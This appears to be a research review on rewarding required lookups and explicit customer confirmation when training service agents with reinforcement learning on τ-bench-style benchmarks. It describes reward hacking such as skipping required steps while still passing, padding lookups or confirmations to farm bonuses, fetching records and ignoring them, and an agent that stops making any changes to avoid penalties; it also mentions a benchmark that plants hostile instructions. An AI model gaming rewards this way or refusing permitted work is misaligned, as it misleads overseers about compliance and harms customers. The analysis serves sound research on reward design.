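# Rewarding required lookups and explicit user confirmation before consequential tool calls

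## What operator policies require before a change, and what the usual reward checks

A service agent is a language model that a company connects to its records and uses to serve customers. It talks with them in ordinary language, in writing or speech, and can also issue tool calls, which are short structured commands that other software carries out. Some are lookups, which fetch a record without changing it. Others are write calls, which make changes such as cancelling a booking, issuing a refund or replacing a delivery address. A needless lookup usually wastes a second or so, but a mistaken write call can lose a customer their seat, and some writes are hard to undo.

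Companies therefore give the agent an operator policy, a set of written rules that includes what must happen before a write call. The policy typically requires the agent to look up the record, check that the customer is eligible, and get explicit confirmation, meaning a clear "yes" from the customer to the stated details of the action. Developers mostly score these agents on what the database contains when the conversation ends, but an agent can skip a required step and still leave the database in the correct state. This raises the questions of how training could reward the steps themselves and whether doing so makes the final decision right more often.

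### The rules in the standard test policies

Much of the public research uses one family of benchmarks. The company Sierra released τ-bench in 2024 with a mock online shop and a mock airline, each with a database, tools and a policy document. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both and added a mock telephone company. A later edition, τ³-bench, adds a banking domain, and EvalScope's *tau3 bench* page lists more than 75 corrections to the older tasks.

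Under the retail policy, the agent must first authenticate the customer by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied the ID. Before any cancellation, modification, return or exchange, the agent must also "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed".

Each kind of change also has its own conditions. An agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending", and must check the status first. The customer must confirm the order number and give one of two accepted reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". An agent may process a return only if the order's status is "delivered", and the refund can go only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. An agent can swap items in a pending order only once and can't modify or cancel the order afterward,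 so it must remind the customer to name every item they want changed.

The agent may not send a message and make a tool call in the same turn. To get confirmation before a change, it has to send the summary, wait for an answer, and only then issue the write call. Anyone checking the transcript afterwards can look for that sequence.

The airline policy has the same confirmation rule for actions that update the booking database. Oddly, the examples it gives in brackets (booking, changing flights, baggage, cabin or passenger details) leave out cancellation. A cancellation does update the database, so the natural reading is that the rule covers it, as the retail policy does in so many words. To cancel a flight, the agent must obtain the user ID, the reservation number and the reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent has to hand over to a human. Otherwise it may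 cancel on any one of four grounds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline itself cancelled the flight;
- it is a business-class booking;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason.

The policy includes a warning that the API, the software interface behind the cancellation tool, does not check these rules, so the agent must. If the agent calls the tool on an ineligible booking, the tool cancels it anyway.

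The telecom policy is looser about consent, with no general rule requiring a "yes" and only specific ones, such as confirming the price before adding data or changing a plan. It is stricter about the order of steps. The agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request (again, the tool won't check), and after payment it must verify that the status has changed to "paid" before telling the customer so.

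### What a checker would have to read

A program could verify none of the retail policy's requirements just by inspecting the write call. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built a system that steers an agent through a policy while it works. They first split each policy by hand into single requirements and sorted these by the evidence needed to verify them. A program can verify an argument-level requirement from the values the agent fills in for the call's arguments, plus some arithmetic. For a process-level requirement, the checker must read the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup. They put requirements in a separate workflow-level group when a step must also follow the outcome of another required step.

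The retail policy came to 28 requirements. Of these, 27 are process-level, one is workflow-level (the two-part procedure for passing a customer to a human), and none are argument-level. Thirteen depend only on the dialogue, including the explicit "yes", and 14 depend only on a prior lookup, including the order-status checks. The remaining requirement, authentication, depends on both.

In the airline policy, by contrast, 14 of the 43 requirements can be checked from a call's arguments. An airline booking call contains the whole reservation, so a program can count the passengers and reject a booking with six. Retail write calls contain mostly identification numbers, and an order number doesn't show whether the order has shipped. Only one of the 50 telecom requirements is argument-level. Another 27 are workflow-level, and nearly all of those come from the troubleshooting manual and the billing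 procedure.

One team made these counts by hand, giving every rule equal weight. Several of the 28 aren't steps required before a write (one forbids made-up information and subjective recommendations, and another limits the agent to one tool call per turn). But the main finding, that a reward that checks only the arguments of retail write calls can't verify any retail requirement, doesn't depend on the exact split.

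A check that reads the history only at the write call can also miss an earlier privacy breach. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats τ-bench's authentication rule as a constraint on sequence, requiring the agent to establish who the customer is before opening their records. In one test case, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. An agent running under DynaGuard, a guardrail model that screens agents' output, opened the order and disclosed its details before authenticating anyone or making any write call. Kang and colleagues class authentication as a flat requirement, which a checker can confirm at the write call from evidence gathered in any sequence. That protects the order from a wrong change but doesn't protect the privacy of the record, since a stranger may already have heard its contents.

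### Simulated customers and reinforcement learning

Training an agent on live customers would be slow and risky, so researchers use a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer. In τ²-bench, the simulator receives a script with the reason for calling, what the customer does and doesn't know, and instructions for different turns the conversation may take. The simulator should reveal information gradually and invent nothing. In one script, a customer named Ivan Hernandez wants an air purifier removed from an order. If that isn't possible, he will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card.

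Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample, and found errors by the user simulator in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Most errors were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, the error made the task impossible to complete. These errors matter especially for confirmation, because in training every "yes" comes from such a simulator.

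A rollout is one complete simulated conversation, including its tool calls. Reinforcement learning produces many rollouts, gives each a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. An outcome reward scores the end result, while a process reward scores the steps leading to it and can be used with an outcome reward or instead of one.

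A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. ("Policy" here is the field's word for the model's own behaviour and has nothing to do with operator policies.) Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, who trained voice agents on τ²-bench tasks, give a compact version. The model attempts the same task four times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how far it scored above or below its siblings:

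advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A cap limits how much any one update can improve the training objective by moving the model away from the version that produced the rollouts. When the reward is a single score for the whole conversation, everything the model wrote in that rollout gets the same advantage, including the greeting, the lookup, the question to the customer and the write call.

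GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, so if all four attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. In Fan and colleagues' voice setting, where nearly every attempt failed, only 16% of groups provided any learning signal under the outcome reward. GRPO also reinforces two rollouts with the same score equally, no matter how differently the agent behaved in them.

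### The reward as a product of checks

So everything turns on what the reward measures. The τ²-bench score has five possible components, each either 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

R = database × information × writes × device × language

Each task uses only some of the five components. The evaluator multiplies their scores, so one failure makes the total 0. Fan and colleagues used this evaluator unchanged as the outcome part of their training reward, so it is a fair example of the usual reward in practice.

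| Check | What the software compares | Does a skipped lookup lower it? | Does a missing "yes" lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The final database with the one that a reference sequence of actions produces | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Information | The agent's messages with text that the task requires, such as a confirmation number | Only if the agent needed the lookup to find that text | No |
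| Writes | The agent's write calls and arguments with the expected ones | No | No |
| Device | The state of the customer's phone with the expected state | Not by itself | No |
| Language | The conversation with statements in plain English that should be true of it | If a statement covers the lookup | If a statement covers the "yes" |

The scheme relies mainly on a database check, in which the software replays the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. Lookups don't change the database, and the customer's "yes" appears only in the conversation, so the comparison can't show whether the agent did the required lookups or got confirmation.

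The check on writes comes closer to testing the required steps. Fan and colleagues describe it as covering the required write calls. Barres and colleagues define it more broadly, as a test of whether every call in the task's listed solution occurs somewhere in the conversation. Under that definition, a task author could list a lookup in the solution, and an agent that skipped it would fail the check. But the test would ignore order, so an agent that cancelled first and did the lookup afterwards would pass.

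Only the language assertions, then, could detect a missing confirmation. A grader reads the conversation and judges whether a given statement holds. A task author could write "the agent obtained a clear yes before cancelling", but the published examples are vaguer. One is "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Another is that the agent confirmed the refund, which might mean that it asked beforehand or that it announced the refund afterwards. Fan and colleagues remark that the reward never measures how the interaction was conducted. That is true of four of the five checks, but the language check can measure it to some extent, depending on what task authors wrote.

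Many tasks don't use a grading model. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the UK government's version of the benchmark, uses one to check plain-English goals only in the airline domain. Its retail scoring covers tool calls and information given to the customer, and its scoring for most banking tasks depends on the final database. For telecom, Barres and colleagues used only assertions about the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

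The outcome check also has faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. An agent that follows the policy exactly can score 0 if the answer key is wrong. Later editions have repaired many such tasks, but the database check still depends on the reference actions being correct.

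### One cancellation, four rollouts

A worked case makes the consequences easier to follow. It uses the airline policy, and takes the confirmation rule to cover cancellations.

The mock airline's clock is fixed at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. A customer writes that they booked a flight to Boston that morning and want to cancel because their plans have changed. They give their user ID and reservation number. The ticket is economy class without insurance and the airline is running the flight as planned, so the 24-hour rule is the only ground for cancelling. The record shows that they did book it that morning. The customer also booked a separate flight to Chicago that morning, which they want to keep.

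The agent attempts the task four times.

**Rollout A.** The agent opens the Boston reservation and checks the booking time, which was less than 24 hours ago. It tells the customer which flight it will cancel and where the refund will go, then asks whether to proceed. The customer answers "yes", and the agent cancels the flight.

In **Rollout B**, the agent takes the customer's word for when the booking was made. It states the action, gets a "yes" and cancels the booking without opening the record.

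**Rollout C.** The agent opens the record and checks the time, then cancels without showing the customer the details. It has treated the opening request as consent, which is an assumed confirmation.

**Rollout D.** The agent mixes up the two bookings and opens the Chicago one. That reservation is also less than 24 hours old, so the eligibility check passes. The agent lists the Chicago details, and the customer skims the message and answers "yes". The agent then cancels the booking it described, which is the wrong one, even though it completed every step in order.

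A, B and C end in the same database state. If the task uses only the database check, or combines it with checks that all four rollouts pass, the group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the following advantages.

| Rollout | Opened the record | Got an explicit "yes" | Cancelled the right flight | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +0.58 |
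| B | no | yes | yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | yes, the wrong one | yes | no | 0 | −1.73 |

GRPO reinforces the agent's credulity in B and its haste in C as strongly as its care in A. It also discourages everything the agent did in D, including asking before acting, because D's single low score applies to the whole conversation. If D had also succeeded, all the advantages would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about the steps.

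B and C did no harm, since the customer was entitled to cancel, wanted to, and got what they asked for. But the result was right because this customer happened to be honest and have no conditions. In B the agent had no way of knowing that the customer was entitled to cancel, and in C it gave the customer no chance to look at the terms.

The benchmark also contains customers for whom that fails. According to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* page, the customer in airline task 48 makes the same claim about booking this morning, but the record shows a booking 13 days old. The task list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has a milder variant in which the booking is between one and two days old and the customer insists that someone has already approved the cancellation. An agent with B's habit would cancel in both cases and fail the database check. An agent with C's habit would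 fail with Ivan Hernandez, who doesn't want his order cancelled if the money can't go to a gift card and would object if the agent, before cancelling, told him where the refund was going.

An outcome reward can therefore penalise skipped steps only in tasks where skipping them changes the result. How much an agent learns about lookups and confirmation depends on how many of its simulated customers are wrong about their own bookings or would answer "no" when asked to confirm. If most are truthful and agreeable, an agent can score well while following procedure poorly. In Kang and colleagues' audit, an agent without guidance met every applicable procedural check in only about 35% of the telecom conversations that passed the outcome test.

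## Theory: what different rewards for a required step teach an agent

To reward a required step, a developer first needs a program that can decide from the transcript whether the agent took it. For a lookup followed by a confirmation, the test fits into one rule. A write call complies only if, earlier in the conversation:

- a lookup of the same record succeeded;
- the agent then stated the details of the change, and the customer answered with a clear "yes";
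- those details match what the write call does.

The rule works mainly because the lookup and the user's confirmation must match the tool call. If the rule required only some lookup and some "yes", an agent could satisfy it by opening the Boston booking, getting the user's agreement to cancel Boston, and then canceling Chicago.

Kamath and colleagues write τ-bench's authentication rule in this form, requiring that the agent's earlier customer search found someone, that the order exists, and that this person owns it. Without the ownership condition, a customer could authenticate as themselves and then ask about somebody else's order. The rule language in *MENTOR* (2026) can also require that an identifier came from an earlier lookup. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) turns similar rules into a compliance score that can serve as a training reward.

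A user's confirmation doesn't make an ineligible change acceptable, even when it matches the change the agent makes. In one test case in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a simulated customer asks to cancel a reservation that meets none of the policy's grounds for cancelling. The agent asks for confirmation, the customer gives it, and the agent cancels. So a complete rule also has to check what the lookup returned, such as the booking time, against the policy.

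The rule must also specify how many changes one "yes" covers. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) counts violations in airline conversations by treating each confirmation as covering only one write call, and notes that violation rates are lower if one "yes" can cover a batch.

Mistakes in the rule carry over into training. Yu also trained agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. Of the 570 successful training rollouts there, 71 broke a rule, but in 26 of those 71 the rule had rejected the write call that the user had asked for. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's rollouts through the checker before training, to find legitimate changes that the checker would reject.

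### Four reward designs

Let O be 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if not. Let L be 1 if a matching lookup came before the write call, and C be 1 if a matching "yes" did. Assume for now that the checker judges all three correctly. Four designs cover most of what developers do:

- **Outcome only:** R = O
- **Added bonus:** R = 0.6 × O + 0.2 × L + 0.2 × C
- **Penalty per skipped step:** R = O − λ × (number of skipped steps), where λ is the size of the penalty
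- **Gated reward:** R = O × L × C

The table applies the different rewards to the four attempts at cancelling the Boston flight. Rollout A did everything properly, B skipped the lookup, and C skipped the confirmation. D cancelled the wrong booking, but its lookup and the user's "yes" both match that cancellation, so it scores 1 on both steps. The penalty is 0.5 per step, and the advantages use the population standard deviation of the four scores.

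| Design | Rewards (A, B, C, D) | Advantages (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Added bonus | 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | +1.15, +0.23, +0.23, −1.61 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Gated | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation (*From Absolute to Relative*, 2026). This changes the size of the advantages but never their sign.

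The added bonus still reinforces both rule-breakers, B and C. It reinforces A five times as strongly, and only A earns the full 1.0, so compliance is the better strategy in the long run. But D's failure pulls the group average down to 0.75, just below the 0.8 that B and C each score. If D had been a second copy of A, the scores would have been 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, and the rule-breakers would have had advantages of −1. Training can therefore reinforce a skipped lookup early on, when many attempts fail, and suppress it later, when most succeed. Pushing B and C below the average in the original group would require a weight above 0.25 for each step, which would leave less than half the reward for getting the decision right.

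The bonus and the penalty are equivalent as long as every rollout contains one write call. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. The 0.6/0.2/0.2 bonus therefore gives exactly the same advantages as a penalty with λ = 1/3. The two designs differ when the agent makes no write call, or when it can collect a bonus more than once.

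A penalty lets the developer choose how a skipped step compares with a wrong decision. In this group, B and C are reinforced if λ is below 0.5 and suppressed if it is above. At λ = 1, the scores equal those of the gate. Above 1, a harmless shortcut scores worse than cancelling the wrong flight. Few companies would want that for a routine change, but some might for a large payment.

Under a gate, shortcuts earn no reward from the start. However, D gets the same −0.58 as B and C, so the update discourages a careful failure as much as a skipped step. The gate also leaves more groups in which every attempt has the same score, and the agent learns nothing from those. Suppose an agent gets the database right in half its attempts but completes both steps in only a tenth of those. Under the outcome reward, 87.5% of groups of four have mixed scores. Under the gate, one attempt in twenty scores 1,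 so only about 19% of groups have mixed scores. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) make the same criticism of outcome-only training and recommend penalising the path while rewarding the outcome. With a penalty, a careful failure still scores above a careless one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify another weakness of adding rewards together, which is that GRPO can't distinguish different ways of reaching the same total. B and C, for example, have different faults but both total 0.8. The researchers instead normalise each reward separately within the group, then add the results. This would change nothing for these four rollouts, because each check fails exactly once and so has the same spread. It matters when one step is much rarer than the others.

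Changing the reward weights may not help much either. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Brevity was easier to learn, and on a set of competition problems, reducing the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked better, raising accuracy on those problems from 53.1% to 57.7% with their method. Asking for confirmation is probably also easier to learn than choosing the right booking, so an agent might earn its step bonuses long before its decisions improve.

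Copying their condition directly would be a mistake, though. If the step bonuses are available only for correct outcomes, the four rollouts score 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and the rule-breakers' advantages rise to +0.39. Enforcing a procedure requires the reverse, making the outcome reward depend on the steps, as the gated design does.

### When the outcome reward is enough

Sometimes a developer needs none of this, because skipping the step already costs the agent enough. Suppose a share q of customers misstate a fact that decides their case, such as when they booked. An agent that opens the record and applies the rule correctly is right every time. An agent that trusts the customer is right for the remaining 1 − q. The gain in expected correctness from looking up is

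1 − (1 − q) = q.

Looking up the booking adds an average of 0.10 to the outcome reward per conversation if 10% of customers are wrong about their booking, and nothing if none are.

Real agents sometimes misread what they fetch, so the gain from a lookup is, more generally, the share of decisions it corrects minus the share it spoils. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, measured both shares by running a model on 2,317 questions about images with and without its search and zoom tools. The tools turned 21.9% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 17 percentage points. The gain varied widely between test sets. The figures were 50.3% and 1.2% on one that needs web searches, but 12.4% and 9.8% on one with very detailed pictures, where an outcome reward would do little to encourage tool use. A developer could similarly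 estimate q for a set of simulated customers by comparing each customer's claims with the database.

A small q is even less useful with GRPO, because all the attempts in a group face the same customer. If the customer is truthful, attempts succeed with or without the lookup, so their scores don't depend on it. The agent can learn about lookups from the outcome only when the customer is mistaken and some attempts in the group include the lookup while others don't. If 5% of customers are mistaken and the agent already looks up the record in 90% of its attempts, about 34% of groups of four contain both behaviours. The agent can then learn about lookups from the outcome in only about 1.7% of all groups.

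Training may also penalise lookups, for instance through a penalty on long conversations. The outcome reward then favours looking up only if q exceeds the penalty for a lookup. If q is zero, any penalty will train the agent out of looking up.

The same reasoning applies to confirmation. Let s be the share of customers who would correct or withdraw their request after hearing its details. If the agent acts on what they say, asking raises expected correctness by s. This share depends on how often the agent's intended change differs from what the customer wants and how often the customer notices the difference. In rollout D the customer didn't notice, so asking gained nothing.

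Shortcuts can score well even when these shares aren't tiny. If 10% of customers misstate the facts and a different 5% would withdraw, an agent that skips both steps still gets 85% of its decisions right.

### What this means for simulated customers

The scripts for the simulated customers set q and s, so they are in effect part of the reward. The simulated customers don't need to be mistaken at the same rate as real ones. A company whose customers are wrong 2% of the time can write scripts in which 30% are, since the purpose is to make the lookup matter in enough groups. Mistaken customers must also sound like truthful ones, because the q that matters is the one among customers who open the conversation in the same way. If all the mistaken customers are pushy, or all claim that a colleague already approved the refund, an agent can learn to do the lookup only when customers talk that way.

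To test confirmation, some scripts need a condition that comes up only when the customer hears the details. A good example is Ivan Hernandez, the τ²-bench customer who will cancel only if the refund can go to a gift card. The expected database has to reflect that condition, so the order should stay unchanged if the customer would refuse. The simulator also has to object reliably when the details are wrong, because asking has no benefit if the simulator accepts the wrong flight.

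Truthful, eligible customers still need to be common in training. Yu found that an agent can learn to avoid a tool if training rarely shows a permitted use of it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the compliant training rollouts contained no legitimate money transfers, and permitted transfers on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 conversations after training. Permitted examples aren't always enough, since an agent stopped creating calendar entries on the travel tasks even though the pool of rollouts contained 25 legitimate uses.

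Yu also points out that a compliance check adds little when success already implies compliance. Only 10 of the 189 successful airline rollouts collected without a live checker broke a rule. Writing harder customers into a benchmark makes success a better sign of compliance, because shortcuts then fail the outcome check too. It can't rule out every shortcut, because an agent that cancels without asking will always get the right result when the customer wants to cancel and is entitled to.

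### Potential-based shaping and its limit

Reinforcement learning has an older method for rewarding intermediate steps safely. Extra rewards meant to guide an agent often produce odd behaviour, so Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when such rewards can be added without changing which behaviour is best.

A talk by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple example. A cyclist must move right along a row of positions to reach a goal worth 100, and every move subtracts 1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. Each move right then adds a net 2 and each move left subtracts 1, so every round trip earns 1, and a cyclist who rides back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal is worth. This happened in a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated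 cyclist for riding towards its target but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

The solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward the change in potential. For a move from state s to state s′ the extra reward is

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If the cyclist gains 3 for moving right, it must now lose 3 for moving back, and the round trip earns nothing extra. Over a whole episode without discounting (γ = 1), all the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is always zero, the extra total is −Φ(start), which is the same whatever the agent does. The best behaviour under the shaped reward is therefore the best behaviour under the original one, and vice versa. Bahrpeyma (2026),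 in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this form is also necessary, apart from rescaling the original reward. Any other extra reward that depends on the transition can change the best behaviour in some environment.

For required steps, that guarantee is exactly the difficulty. Give the conversation a potential of 0.2 for a completed lookup and another 0.2 for a "yes", and return it to zero at the end:

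| Rollout | Lookup | "Yes" | Return to zero | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The totals again equal the outcome rewards. If the outcome reward gives no value to a lookup, shaping can't add any, because a method that preserves every optimal policy also preserves the ones that skip the step. If a developer leaves out the return to zero, A finishes with 1.4 and B with 1.2, but the shaping is then just an added bonus and is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, for this guarantee to hold in tasks that end, every terminal state must have zero potential.

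When the steps do affect the outcome, shaping can still speed up learning by giving credit at the turn where the agent opens the record, but the training method must score turns separately. If GRPO is given only the total for each conversation, the extra reward is the same for every attempt and cancels out when the mean is subtracted. *TACO* (2026) uses shaping to train tool-using agents and applies it to groups and whole rollouts. It presents the theorem as an argument that the design is sound, but does not claim that the guarantee holds for the full training procedure.

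A company that wants confirmation for its own sake, even from customers who would have said "yes" anyway, therefore has to change which behavior earns the most reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) observes that even a bonus the agent can earn only once changes which rollouts it prefers. Here that change is intended, but it means the theorem no longer protects against gaming.

### How an agent can game a step reward

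If every lookup earns a bonus, the easiest way for an agent to exploit it is to make more lookups. At 0.2 each, five pointless lookups earn as much as a correct outcome. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same failure in a robot footballer whose rewards for reaching the ball come to outweigh those for scoring. Long and colleagues found that crediting well-aimed calls alone led to many more calls and a collapse in accuracy on search questions. In one example, the agent's first search returned the video game release date it needed, but it made eight more searches before answering.

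Their full reward pays once for each piece of evidence that the task needs. Before scaling, and for a task with one such piece, it works as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First call aimed at the needed evidence | +0.3 |
| The agent's reasoning picks up the information | +0.7 |
| Call aimed at nothing the task needs | −0.3 |
| Repeated call for the same evidence | −0.1 |

The penalty for repeats is small enough that retrying a failed call can still be worthwhile. A retry loses 0.1 whether or not it works and earns 0.7 with probability p, so it raises the expected reward whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14%. A service agent also needs to be able to retry, since a booking system may time out or a customer may mistype an order number. A developer could reward one lookup for each record that the policy requires, and treat a second lookup as new if the record has changed in between.

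A more serious exploit is to fetch the record and ignore it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking, where the agent earns a high reward although its reasoning and actions don't depend on what the tools return. A service agent might open a booking that is 13 days old and then cancel it as if it had been made this morning. The rule from the start of the section would still count this as a successful lookup of the right booking unless it also tested the booking date.

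A gate doesn't remove this problem. It makes the agent issue the lookup, but if nothing tests eligibility separately, reading the result is still worth only q. If every customer is truthful, a gated reward can train an agent to look up every record without using any of them. The 0.7 that Long and colleagues give for picking up the information partly addresses this. But a language model judges that from the agent's reasoning after the call, and an agent could restate the booking date there and still disregard it. Mistaken customers test this better, because the agent's decision has to change with the record.

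An agent can collect extra reward by repeating confirmations, just as it can by repeating lookups. If every "yes" earns 0.2, the agent can summarise the cancellation, get agreement, and then earn another 0.2 by asking whether the customer is really sure. Rewarding confirmation only once per write call removes this gain, and a small penalty for repeating a question about unchanged details means that asking again lowers the total reward. If the price or the flight has changed since the customer agreed, the agent should ask again without a penalty, because the earlier "yes" is outdated.

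*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) takes a stricter approach for agents that work through a command line. It discourages padding only with penalties, so there is no extra reward to collect. It penalises the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, and any turn before the last that contains no action. The penalty on turns without an action wouldn't work in customer service, where the agent has to use such a turn to ask for confirmation.

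Subtracting reward for skipped steps can also be exploited, because an agent that makes no write call can't skip a step before one. With a penalty of 1 per skipped step, a successful cancellation that skips both steps scores −1, while leaving the booking alone scores 0. A compliant cancellation would score 1, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to produce one does better by refusing. Yu saw this result in τ²-bench's airline domain after training an agent to prefer compliant rollouts over rule-breaking ones. The agent had averaged 0.78 write calls per conversation and then made none in 60 conversations. Its violations disappeared, but its success rate fell only from 40.0% to 31.7%, since many requests in such benchmarks should end in a refusal. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports that 24 of 50 tasks have a reference solution with no write call. A developer who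 tracked only violations and overall success could easily miss that the agent had stopped making changes, so Yu also reports the number of write calls.

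## Audits of finished conversations: correct outcomes reached without the required steps

How much the choice of reward matters depends on how often agents skip a required step and still get the right result. Several teams have measured this by running an agent on a benchmark, taking the runs scored as correct, and checking the transcripts for skipped steps.

### Replaying the policy's checks on a transcript

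*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2026) is the narrowest of these audits, checking only for missing lookups. It uses ToolGuard, an existing system in which a language model turns a written policy into short Python functions called guards. A guard normally runs just before a write call and blocks the call if it would break a rule. *Near-Miss* instead runs the guards on finished conversations.

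Suppose the agent cancelled a reservation. The audit program loads the cancellation guard and runs it on that reservation number. The guard needs the booking time to test the 24-hour rule, so it looks up the reservation details. The program then searches the earlier part of the conversation for the same lookup, or any other that returned the same information. If it finds one, the agent had the facts it needed. If it finds none but the final database is correct, the run is a near-miss.

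Accepting equivalent lookups keeps the audit from flagging careful agents. For example, to confirm that a flight is available, an agent can check its status or run a search that lists available flights. A customer's statement doesn't count as a source.

The researchers tried two ways of searching the history. In one, a language model reads the conversation to find the information. In the other, a model writes a search program in advance, which people can inspect and correct before using it. To compare the two, one of the researchers annotated about 400 runs by hand, half with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and half with Kimi K2.5, and found near-misses in 7% of each half. Precision in the table is the share of flagged runs that were real near-misses, and recall is the share of real near-misses that the method flagged.

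| Search method | Model used for it | Claude Sonnet 4 runs: precision, recall | Kimi K2.5 runs: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Program written in advance | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41, 1.00 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Model reads the history | GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00, 0.71 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Model reads the history | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.74, 1.00 |

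The perfect scores are slightly less impressive than they look, because each agent had only about 14 near-misses (7% of 200 runs) and the researchers chose the winning program using the same runs they scored it on. The GPT-5.1-Codex program often missed lookups that were in the runs, and using it would have given near-miss rates of 17% and 20% instead of 7%. Anyone reusing the method on another policy would need to annotate some runs first.

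For the main measurement, six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times, giving 200 runs per model. The tasks came from τ²-verified, a corrected edition of τ²-bench.

| Agent | Runs that failed the benchmark | Runs with a write call (of 200) | Near-misses, share of all runs | Near-misses, share of runs with a write call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 48.0% | 98 | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 97 | 7.0% | 14.4% |
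| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 85 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 116 | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 93 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 61.1% | 144 | 6.1% | 8.4% |

The last column shows the headline result, 8–17%. Its denominator includes every run with at least one write call, even those that ended in the wrong state, but near-misses by definition ended in the right state. The share among successful runs with a write call must therefore be at least as high, and for some models it is clearly higher. Qwen2.5-72b passed only about 78 of its 200 runs. Even if all of those included a write call, its 12 or so near-misses would make up at least 15% of them, so its apparently good 8.4% is partly due to the failed runs in the denominator. Rabinovich and colleagues also advise caution about that figure because the model made so many unnecessary changes.

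GPT-5-chat had the lowest rate of outright policy violations and the highest rate of near-misses. Across the six models, the researchers found no clear relation between the two rates, so a developer can't infer from a low violation rate that an agent checks its facts.

Most near-misses involved changing a reservation's flights. The lookup agents skipped most often was the new flight's status, which the policy requires to be "available". The researchers added this lookup tool because the benchmark lacked it, so the rates might differ on the standard version. Agents also tended to reuse the payment method from the original reservation without checking that it was still on the customer's account. In several runs, the agent cancelled based on what the customer said without verifying it, as in rollout B of the Boston example.

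The study covers neither explicit confirmation nor the rules on what an agent may disclose. An agent that opened the right record and then cancelled without asking for confirmation, as in rollout C, would pass this audit.

### Adding the agent's statements to the audit

At Amadeus, a travel technology company, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, cast a much wider net. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, compares four pairs of things in each transcript:

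- the agent's actions with the policy (policy compliance);
- its statements about the policy with the policy's actual text (policy faithfulness);
- its statements about prices, dates and other data with what the tools returned (data faithfulness);
- its statements about what it has done with the tool calls it made (execution consistency).

Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered their direct questions. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the researchers multiply all six by the benchmark's own score:

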